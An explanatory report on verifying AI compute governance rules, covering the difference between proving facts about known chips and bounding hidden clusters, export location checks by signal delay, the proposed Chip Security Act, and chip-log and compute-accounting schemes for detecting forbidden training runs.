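# Which rules on AI computing power need proof that no larger hidden cluster exists

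## What is the difference between proving what a chip did and proving that no other chips exist?

Laws, export controls and proposed treaties increasingly regulate artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and rules can specify amounts of computing power. Every such rule raises the problem of verification, which *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) defines as confirming whether actors comply with what they agreed. The difficulty depends greatly on what needs to be proved. A government might want proof that a particular chip is in Norway, or that a company has no more than 10,000 chips.

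An inspector can prove the sentence about Norway by finding the chip in a hall outside Oslo and reading its serial number. No fact about any other chip can make that sentence false. The sentence about the company is harder to prove. If the inspector counts 10,000 chips in the company's halls, the company has at least 10,000, but it could have another 5,000 in a rented warehouse. The inspector can't confirm a "no more than" claim by counting the chips on display, because a single extra chip elsewhere would make it false.

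A *positive proof* is evidence that a stated fact is true of a known chip, site or job. An *upper bound* is assurance that a party's total computing power, including anything undeclared, does not exceed a stated amount. Some rules on AI chips need only positive proofs, while others also need an upper bound, which usually takes more effort to establish.

### Chips, clusters and operations

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Shavit (2023) proposed an early design for monitoring these chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He describes large-scale training as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and distinguishes accelerators from gaming processors, which exchange data with one another more slowly.

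Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 100 high-end gaming processors as 33 H100s. They compared theoretical speeds in eight-bit arithmetic. Another precision could give a different figure, so a rule that uses the unit has to specify the conversion. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents with a 10-megawatt facility.

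A cluster is a set of accelerators connected closely enough to work on one job, at one site or across linked sites. Baker and colleagues also use the word for large numbers of chips scattered over many places, provided that a single entity controls them. They admit that this usage is unconventional, but it keeps anyone from escaping the definition by spreading chips around.

FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a total. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast enough networking, which is a rate. Ansari describes both rules. A cluster running at the American rate would reach the European total in 10⁵ seconds, or about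 28 hours. A cluster a hundredth of that size would need about 116 days. Real clusters fall short of their rated speed, so both would take longer. A limit in FLOP therefore corresponds to a particular number of chips only if the running time is also fixed, and a fairly small cluster can exceed the limit if nobody finds it for a few months.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its identity, state or activity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's version, describes a report that contains measurements and data identifying the chip's firmware and driver. Whoever checks the report compares the measurements with a list of allowed values. A match is good evidence that a genuine chip is running approved software, but *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the standard mechanisms don't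 establish the machine's physical location. So even the sentence about Norway needs evidence besides the signature, and a signed report carries no information about chips that don't send one.

### Correct and complete

Most verification schemes start with a declaration in which the regulated party lists its chips, its jobs or both. Adapting an idea from nuclear inspection, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check that declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if every entry is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the rule covers.

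A company's list of chips can leave some out or misdescribe the ones it includes. Suppose a rule sets a limit of 10,000 accelerators, and a company lists 9,000 but owns 3,000 more. All 9,000 are where the list places them, so the list is correct but incomplete, and the company is 2,000 chips over the limit. Now suppose the company lists all 12,000 but describes 3,000 of them as an older, slower model that the rule exempts. The list is then complete but incorrect. An inspector can catch the false description by examining the listed chips. To catch the omission, the inspector has to search for chips that aren't on the list, and needs some idea of where to look.

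Whether a list is complete also depends on what the rule covers. A list that omits the office's gaming machines is complete if the rule covers only data-centre accelerators, but it may be incomplete if the rule covers all computing power above some amount.

Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction between verifying declared material and establishing that no undeclared material exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared sites until undeclared material turned up elsewhere. It now issues different conclusions depending on what it has established. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only declared material because it was still evaluating whether undeclared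 material was absent.

Some nuclear agreements do not require inspectors to establish that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or facilities. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes item-specific agreements, which apply only to the material, equipment and facilities they name. Inspectors look for diversion or misuse of those items, but their objectives do not include searching the rest of the country. A comprehensive agreement adds that search. Anyone drafting a rule on AI chips has the same choice and should make it deliberately.

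### Three domains

Completeness always applies to a domain, the collection from which nothing may be missing. For AI chips, the domain can be the working time of one known chip, all the chips on a known list or at a known site, or all the chips a party could hold anywhere. The choice of domain matters when, for example, a company lists 100 accelerators and holds N others that it has not listed. Outsiders do not know N, which may be zero.

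An inspector can settle the claim that a listed chip ran no forbidden job in June by accounting for all 720 hours of the month. The claim is negative, but it can be proved well enough because it covers a short, known period. Negative claims become difficult to prove when nobody knows how much there is to search.

The full list is longer but still finite. A hundred chips have 72,000 chip-hours in June. If verified jobs fill 71,000 of them, then no undeclared job on those chips used more than 1,000 chip-hours. Matching all the working time of declared chips to declared jobs is called compute accounting. Shavit's design relies on similar reasoning, since it identifies which training runs happened to help show that a forbidden one did not.

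A list also lets the inspector check a random sample instead of every chip. If the company misused 10 of its 100 chips and the inspector examines 20 at random, using a test that always recognises misuse, the inspector has about a 90% chance of finding at least one misused chip.

Checks on known sites work in much the same way as checks on known lists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. If they do, the inspector can be satisfied that the cluster did no undeclared computing. The proposal excludes undeclared clusters elsewhere from its scope. An unlisted rack inside a known building is an intermediate case, because inspectors can search the building. Baker and colleagues treat it separately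 from a free-standing hidden cluster.

The serial numbers, the June accounts and the sample of 20 would all be the same whether N were 0 or 5,000, so they give no reason to favour either value. Sampling more chips would not help, because an inspector who draws from the list cannot draw a chip that is not on it. Other evidence can occasionally reveal something about N. For example, if the company released a model that 100 chips could not have trained, that would suggest it had used other computing power, though this might have been rented, and a careful violator would avoid leaving such a clue.

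Evidence from outside the list can help bound N, and one source is the world's chip supply. If P is the number of covered chips ever made, and E is the number that inspectors have verified in other hands or as destroyed, then the company holds at most P − E. This bound is only as tight as the records allow. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. That last group is more than 300 times a cap of 10,000 chips, so the subtraction alone cannot show that a company is under such a cap. Shavit's design includes monitoring of the chip supply chain because an owner could otherwise secretly acquire more chips and then "underclaim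 their total" to inspectors.

*Hidden compute* means chips that a party to a rule holds but has not declared. The company in the example could split a forbidden job between the 1,000 unexplained chip-hours on its listed machines and a few weeks on a small unlisted cluster, and each part might fall below the size that inspectors look for. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold of the overall rule.

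### The text of a rule and its purpose

Proof that a developer followed a rule may not show that the rule achieved its purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would ideally have international rules ban dangerous AI development and deployment. They consider this intractable for now because the dangers are too poorly understood to specify, so they focus on verifying a proxy, which is that AI chips are not being used for large training runs. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction. An inspector may confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of FLOP, but someone still has to determine separately whether models below that number are harmless.

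A rule's text and its purpose can require proof about different sets of chips. An export licence might require a particular shipment of chips to stay in the buyer's country, which concerns only a list of known chips. But if the government's aim is to keep a rival state from assembling enough computing power for some military use, it matters what else the rival holds, including chips from other sellers, and the aim could fail even if every licensed chip stayed where it should. Ansari observes that export controls assume an ability to detect diversion through third countries, and to stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent power in the cloud or combining weaker chips, but provide none of these abilities.

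The opposite mismatch is also possible. A *compute cap*, which limits the total computing power that a company or state may hold or connect, requires an upper bound by its wording. But if the cap is meant to prevent the training of a dangerous model, even a perfect bound may not be enough, since a company with 9,000 chips under a cap of 10,000 might train the model anyway. Regulators would then also need to know how the company uses its permitted chips, which the cap's text doesn't cover.

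This suggests asking three questions about every rule's text, and then again about its purpose: what must be true, over which domain it must be true, and what a hidden cluster would undermine.

A hidden cluster would not undermine the proof about the chip in Norway. The same is true for a rule that a company must run the AI model it advertises to customers instead of a cheaper one. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector would only need to check that the declared work took place as declared. For a cap on ownership, they would have inspectors collect declarations of what each party owns and then look for undeclared clusters, without examining how the chips are used. A large enough hidden cluster would invalidate the proof that a party is under the cap.

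A *training-run limit* is more demanding than either when it applies to everything a party does. Such a limit bans training a model with more than a set number of FLOP, or requires a licence to do so. Inspectors must account for the declared chips and also rule out an undeclared cluster large enough to exceed the limit. A party that intends to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weaker. If the search for undeclared clusters is the weaker one, better logs on the declared chips will not make the party more likely to be caught.

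## Can export and location rules be checked one chip at a time?

An American exporter knows which AI chips it has sold, because each chip has a serial number and the invoice records the quantity and the buyer. Anyone checking the sale therefore starts with a list that is complete on the day the chips leave. Checking becomes harder after that, because the buyer can resell the chips or truck them across a border.

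The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, could follow up on a chip sale in several ways. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts them into three categories. End-location verification checks whether the chips remain where the rules allow. End-user verification checks whether the companies that buy or get access to the chips are legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose, which requires evidence about workloads that location and ownership records can't provide.

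To prove full compliance with location and user rules, an exporter would have to show that every chip on the invoice is in an allowed place and has an allowed user. Current US law requires less. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. They must follow up warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs, and they can't protect themselves by discouraging customers from talking about their plans. US law still applies to foreign resellers, but tracing their sales may take cooperation from their governments. Many small resellers handle these chips, so a list of places and users that was complete at the first sale can soon be out of date.

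### Checking places and buyers

Avellar and Grunewald chose methods they think BIS, exporters or auditors could put in place within about a year. The auditors would be independent firms accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. The researchers based the effectiveness ratings in the table on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Method | Who performs it | Cost | Rated effectiveness |
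|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Auditor, exporter's staff or BIS | Review time, much of which software could save | Low |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High, mostly labour | High |
| Remote video inspection | Auditor or BIS | Lower than a visit, but the site needs suitable cameras | Medium |
| Live video walkthrough | Auditor or BIS directs; site staff carry the camera | Lower than a visit | Medium |
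| Random return requests | Auditor or BIS picks the chips; the owner ships them | Shipping, plus storage and trained staff at embassies | High |
| Delay-based location | Chip maker runs the servers; exporter or user starts the check | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Exporter's staff or auditor | Labour-intensive unless software does the screening | Medium |
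| Audits of customer checks | Auditor, with BIS reviewing risky cases | Auditors' and officials' time | Medium |

A document check follows a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. Forged papers defeat this check. An inspector at the site can compare the machines' serial numbers with the records, but inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and request a signed attestation from it.

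Inspectors also need to know what they should find. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show total past shipments but not what is in a building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only operators in a special programme for approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

Video costs less, but a facility could send the auditor synthetic footage. The auditor can make this harder by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

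Random return requests would remove the need for a visit. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from China in time. If an owner had diverted 5% of a large fleet, a request for 50 random chips would have about a 92% chance of including at least one diverted chip.

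This requires a chip registry, a central record of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to cover resales in third countries as well as direct exports, but they doubt that every government would cooperate. If the registry left out those resales, BIS might send its request to a company that no longer owns the chip.

Customer checks work best before the sale. The exporter collects the buyer's ownership structure, its directors and the address of its data centre, then compares them with government lists of restricted parties. Commercial screening software can do much of the searching, but it will miss a front company if its data are incomplete. An auditor can later confirm that the exporter did this properly. These audits have a small completeness problem, because an exporter might not report a problematic customer. BIS could find the omission by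 comparing the exporter's reports with licences and shipment records.

### How a round trip limits distance

Most of these methods give information about a single moment, but delay-based location verification can check a working chip as often as the regulator likes. Its four steps rely on the chip's ability to sign messages and the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. The chip maker gives each chip its own secret key and records the matching public key beside the serial number.
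2. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature against the public key and calculates how far away the chip could be.

The signal covers the distance twice, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a limit of 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km. Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about two-thirds of *c*, so if the whole route is fibre, the limit falls to about 1,000 km. The time *t* also includes the chip's signing time and any network delays, so the true distance is usually shorter.

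Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and the mainland is farther, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both, even if the signal travels at the full speed of light. The reply time can't distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, but a rule that only forbids China doesn't require that. Replies must be much faster near a border. If a data centre with a landmark next door is 150 km from forbidden territory, the round trip must take less than 1 millisecond to rule that territory out.

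Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the distance limit of each one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of delay-based methods between about 10 km and 1,000 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the precision is about 20 miles at best. This is enough to place a chip in a region but not in a particular building.

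GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but the chip would have to report its own position, and IAPS found that someone could fake the satellite signal with about $200 of equipment. Reply delays are harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light. The owner can hold a reply back, but that makes the chip look farther away and weakens the proof that it is somewhere permitted.

Making distance estimates more precise can make them less secure. A regulator might learn that a 10-millisecond reply over the public internet usually means a chip is 500 km away, because traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and then treat every such reply as proof of 500 km. A smuggler with a direct private line, known as dark fibre, could get the same reply from a chip 900 km away. The light-speed limit would still be correct, but the regulator's narrower estimate would be wrong. Putting more landmarks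 near risky borders helps, because a chip that is really nearby can then reply so quickly that the light-speed limit alone shows it is close.

This check assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. If the owner can copy the key, a computer in Singapore can sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the landmark will measure the distance to that computer. A relay in Singapore without the key has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which adds a detectable delay. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing the key in a trusted platform module, a small security component, or something similar. If that component is separate from the accelerator, the design must also stop a smuggler from leaving it behind and shipping only the accelerator. The landmarks need protection too, because anyone who controls one can report false times.

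Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "high", which they define as hard to evade even for well-resourced groups linked to a state. That seems generous, because IAPS considers delay-based methods open to manipulation by moderately and highly advanced adversaries, though it expects them to deter most others. IAPS also gives a lower cost than the table does, at less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. Even the table's higher figure is small compared with the profits of the large chip makers.

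### When a chip stops answering

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, so the method can't track chips in transit or storage. However, a seller who knows the delivery date can notice later that the chips never came online.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips, and 9,900 of them send signed replies from permitted locations. The other 100 may have failed, or they may be in a storeroom or in China. The seller can't tell which, but it has a list of the serial numbers it sold, so it knows which chips didn't reply. If the keys are secure, no more than those 100 can be in the wrong country. This limit doesn't cover chips the company got elsewhere, because they aren't on the list.

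Some chips will go silent because they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 45 chips a year, so 100 silent ones would justify questions, though one small fleet is weak evidence of what is normal. BIS could ask the owner to send in the silent chips. Honest owners could explain the gap this way, since they could take dead chips to an embassy as easily as working ones. But a dead chip can't sign anything, so staff would have to examine it closely to make sure it wasn't a replica.

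These checks work only if chips are required to respond to them, and most chips abroad have not been. Nvidia moved towards such a requirement on 30 November 2026, when it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) and estimates location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia will also carry out physical checks after delivery (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

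The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or roughly 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software offers cryptographic attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the older Hopper generation, including the H100. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and didn't explain how audits would establish location. The number of chips covered is therefore not evidence of how well the system would withstand a buyer determined to cheat.

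### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted audits and certifications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

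In June, the bill's lead sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered a longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defence authorisation bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. The mechanism could be a signed reply to a landmark server, a periodic inventory at the buyer's site, or a regular statement by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. The department could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, which would amount to a chip registry.

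Under the same text, the department's final rule could require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Companies would first have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. BIS could start asking questions without proof of smuggling.

Putting the Chip Security Act into the defence bill gives it a much better chance, because Congress has passed that bill every year for decades. The House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate's version contained the Act by November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Support for the Act grew that month amid scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Megaspeed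 allegedly helped provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the wording, which may differ from Huizenga's, and both chambers still had to pass it.

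Chip makers resisted it for most of this time. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes with approval the Semiconductor Industry Association's description of the required mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is somewhat weaker now that engineers have built a rudimentary delay-based system on H100s and Nvidia cites a tool of this sort as part of its case that its customers comply. Huizenga's text doesn't require delay measurements anyway. That flexibility has a drawback, because a company's regular statement that all its chips are present is much weaker evidence than thousands of signed replies.

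Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Huizenga's text partly addresses this by stating that it doesn't direct the department to require remote kill switches, hardware changes for location checks or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. IAPS says its proposed system would let owners prove an approximate location without invasive monitoring of their machines. But any firmware that answers outside servers adds code that has to be defended, and the bill's wording can't remove that risk.

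Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could route location signals through proxies or switch them off. Signed and timed replies defeat an ordinary proxy, and a registry makes a switched-off chip easy to notice. His point about users is stronger. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location doesn't show which, so customer checks have to distinguish them. If the user rents the chip from abroad, the regulator also needs controls on remote access, which the Commerce Department introduced in November 2026.

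Cost is harder to judge. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and that the Act's new costs to private companies would stay below $214 million a year. The private-sector figure leaves out conditions attached to export licences, so it doesn't capture the full cost to chip makers. Townhall warns of a larger commercial loss if foreign customers switch to suppliers with fewer restrictions, as satellite buyers did after Congress tightened export rules in 1998. IAPS expects the opposite, since governments that can locate chips may have less need to ban sales to whole countries. Neither prediction has been tested on AI chips at scale.

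### The rest of a rival's chips

Even a perfect system under this law would leave many chips unchecked. Huizenga's text doesn't direct the department to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, so someone could buy them there and smuggle them out without putting them on an export list. The text also excludes processors that manufacturers don't design or market for AI data centres. These probably include gaming processors, which have some value for AI work. Chips that another country designs and makes for itself are also outside the system.

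These gaps don't matter for checking a buyer's compliance. A promise to keep 10,000 licensed chips in Malaysia and serve only approved users applies just to the listed chips, like the earlier claim about the chip in Norway. This part of export control therefore doesn't require an upper bound on anyone's total number of chips.

The policy's purpose may need one. A rival's total computing power can be written as

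*T* = *L* + *D* + *U* + *H*

where *L* is what it buys lawfully, *D* is what it gets when buyers divert listed chips, *U* is what it smuggles in from outside any list, and *H* is what it makes at home. Power that it rents abroad would come on top. Licences reveal *L*, and location checks can put a limit on *D*. They put no limit on *U* or *H*, so they put none on *T*.

*H* is already large in China's case. A former congressman who opposes the Act writes in a Townhall opinion article that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Converting these chip counts into computing power, in H100-equivalents, would require knowing which models Huawei shipped. Even if the United States traced every chip it exports, China's total could keep rising.

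Whether that would count as failure depends on the policy's aim. FDD Action wants to make it "more difficult" for China and other adversaries to get the most advanced American technology. Location checks can serve that aim without any estimate of *T*, since each diversion they prevent leaves the rival with fewer American chips. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) describes a more ambitious aim, held by lawmakers who want to "starve China of AI chips". To judge whether that aim has been met, officials have to estimate all the AI chips China has.

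Huizenga's text partly accounts for this. It would require the Commerce Department to assess foreign competitors' chips every year, and would let the department waive the location requirements if, among other conditions, its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips. A large foreign supply could then become a reason to stop checking American chips. But the assessment would cover how well foreign chips compete, and the text doesn't require an estimate of a rival's total computing power.

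## Does a rule on permitted use need a full account of the chips?

An export licence can restrict what a buyer does with its chips as well as where it keeps them. Enforcing a restriction on use requires finding out what the chips computed.

Suppose a company in Malaysia has 1,000 listed H100s and a licence to train medical models but not military ones. In June it trains a medical model on all 1,000 chips for 20 days, and it can prove this. The proof shows that the approved job ran on these chips, but it doesn't rule out other jobs, because it doesn't cover the remaining ten days of June, or 240,000 chip-hours. By Shavit's figures, that would be enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

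The claim about the medical model needs only a positive proof. Proving that nothing else ran requires accounting for every hour on the 1,000 chips, but not for chips elsewhere. Shavit encourages companies to publish detailed training records in coded form, but he points out that this wouldn't prove they hadn't also trained models they didn't disclose. The two claims are easy to confuse because a company that publishes such records seems open about all its training.

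### Fingerprints from the chips

Shavit's 2023 scheme was an early attempt to rule out forbidden training on known chips without making companies hand over their models. It relies on the fact that, during training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. It computes a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with different data. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust, and the owner stores the full copy.
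2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, the random seed and a series of intermediate versions of the model, known as checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns which chips. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner produces a transcript that leads to the weights behind it. The inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the training between them and see whether they get nearly the same result.
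5. If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors compare it with the rules, for example by adding up the FLOP or testing the finished model.

The timing in step 1 must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load compliant weights just beforehand. Steps 4 and 5 would run on a small isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors would never see the data or the weights.

One chip's share of the weights is enough to identify a training run, because it contains millions or billions of values that depend on all the training up to that moment. An owner who ran a forbidden job would have to invent an innocent training history that ends in the same values. Shavit thinks this is probably very hard, but nobody has proved it. Researchers have already fooled an earlier family of methods called proof of learning, which let a developer show that it trained a particular model. A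 cheating owner would have an advantage over the forgers those methods had to stop, because it knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit left a secure version of step 4 as an open problem.

The scheme would also leave some listed chips unmonitored. Scientists use AI chips for climate models and other work, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing something else. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips the owner lets inspectors monitor. Inspectors would know that the exempt chips exist, but not what they ran.

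### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a banned job used a share *f* of the listed chips, and inspectors examine *s* chips at random. If their test always recognises a chip that took part, they miss the job with probability

(1 − *f*)^*s*

With *f* = 1% and *s* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of catching the job. In Shavit's scheme, a chip used for the job might not have saved any weights while running it. He assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, which gives a chip a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. Accounting for the chips that save none lowers the chance of catching the job to 94%.

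Inspectors need about 3/*f* checks to keep the chance at 95%. The number of checks usually grows with the fleet, even though fleet size isn't in the formula, because a rule usually limits the size of a job and not its share of the fleet. If the rule forbids jobs that use 1,000 chips, 300 checks are enough for a fleet of 100,000. A fleet of a million needs 3,000, because the same job takes up only 0.1% of it.

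Shavit worked this out for the whole world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts about twice as many frontier chips as Shavit assumed. If all of them were as fast as he supposed, the staff would have to double, which would still be small for a government agency.

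Several owners could split a banned job. If ten companies each have 100,000 chips and each lend 100 of them to the job, 300 checks at one company have a 26% chance of finding it, while 300 checks at each of the ten have a 95% chance. Shavit therefore suggests that an international inspectorate sample everyone's chips as if they belonged to one large owner.

If the banned job ran entirely on unlisted chips, *f* is zero, and so is the chance of catching it.

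Even on listed chips, sampling may catch a violation too late. If inspectors discover a training run thirty days after it ends, the owner may already have copied the model to other machines. Inspectors who want to intervene during the run can look for runs that have reached, say, a quarter of the forbidden size, but smaller runs take more checks to find.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The scheme depends on the chips' own logs, so it is only as reliable as the chips' security. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also describe a form of compute accounting using sensors outside the chips.

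The owner declares its jobs, and inspectors rerun random parts of them to confirm that they took place. The inspectors then work out how many chip-hours those jobs explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (rated operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves. Electricity meters on the servers show how many hours the chips were active, and any large difference between the two totals is suspicious.

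Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 is rated at about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run would take 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, which is nearly the whole month, but only 5.6 million at 50%. If the inspectors assume 40% and the company reached 50%, it can hide 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work. That is more than four times the compute used to train Chinchilla, the language model in Shavit's title.

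Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high utilisation, so that a company can't gain hidden capacity through clever engineering. An honest company with weaker engineers would then appear to be hiding something, so they suggest giving such companies technical help to reach the assumed level. Utilisation of about 50% is already common in training. Across all kinds of work, though, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and a cluster that serves many customers will be much harder to model than one running a single large job.

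Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the type of job, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. Training programs also often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so a chip performs more operations than the declared job requires. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. A cheat might defeat this by running the job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern the same, but Baker and colleagues don't know how feasible that is.

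All these methods need reliable proof of each declared job. A company could falsely claim to have run a job twice, or submit code padded with operations that its chips never carried out. Either trick would hide chip-hours that the company spent on something else. Weak proofs of declared jobs therefore undermine the claim that nothing else ran, even if the meters are perfect.

The margin of error also grows with the fleet. If inspectors can explain all but 5% of the chips' time, the unexplained time equals that of 500 chips in a fleet of 10,000 and 50,000 chips in a fleet of a million.

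### Watching the cables

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that rival states won't trust the same complex chip. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and he says they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design therefore records what goes into and out of a group of chips, as the earlier proposal to fingerprint a data centre's traffic does. Operators could add it to existing data centres, but he thinks that to be acceptable it would have to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

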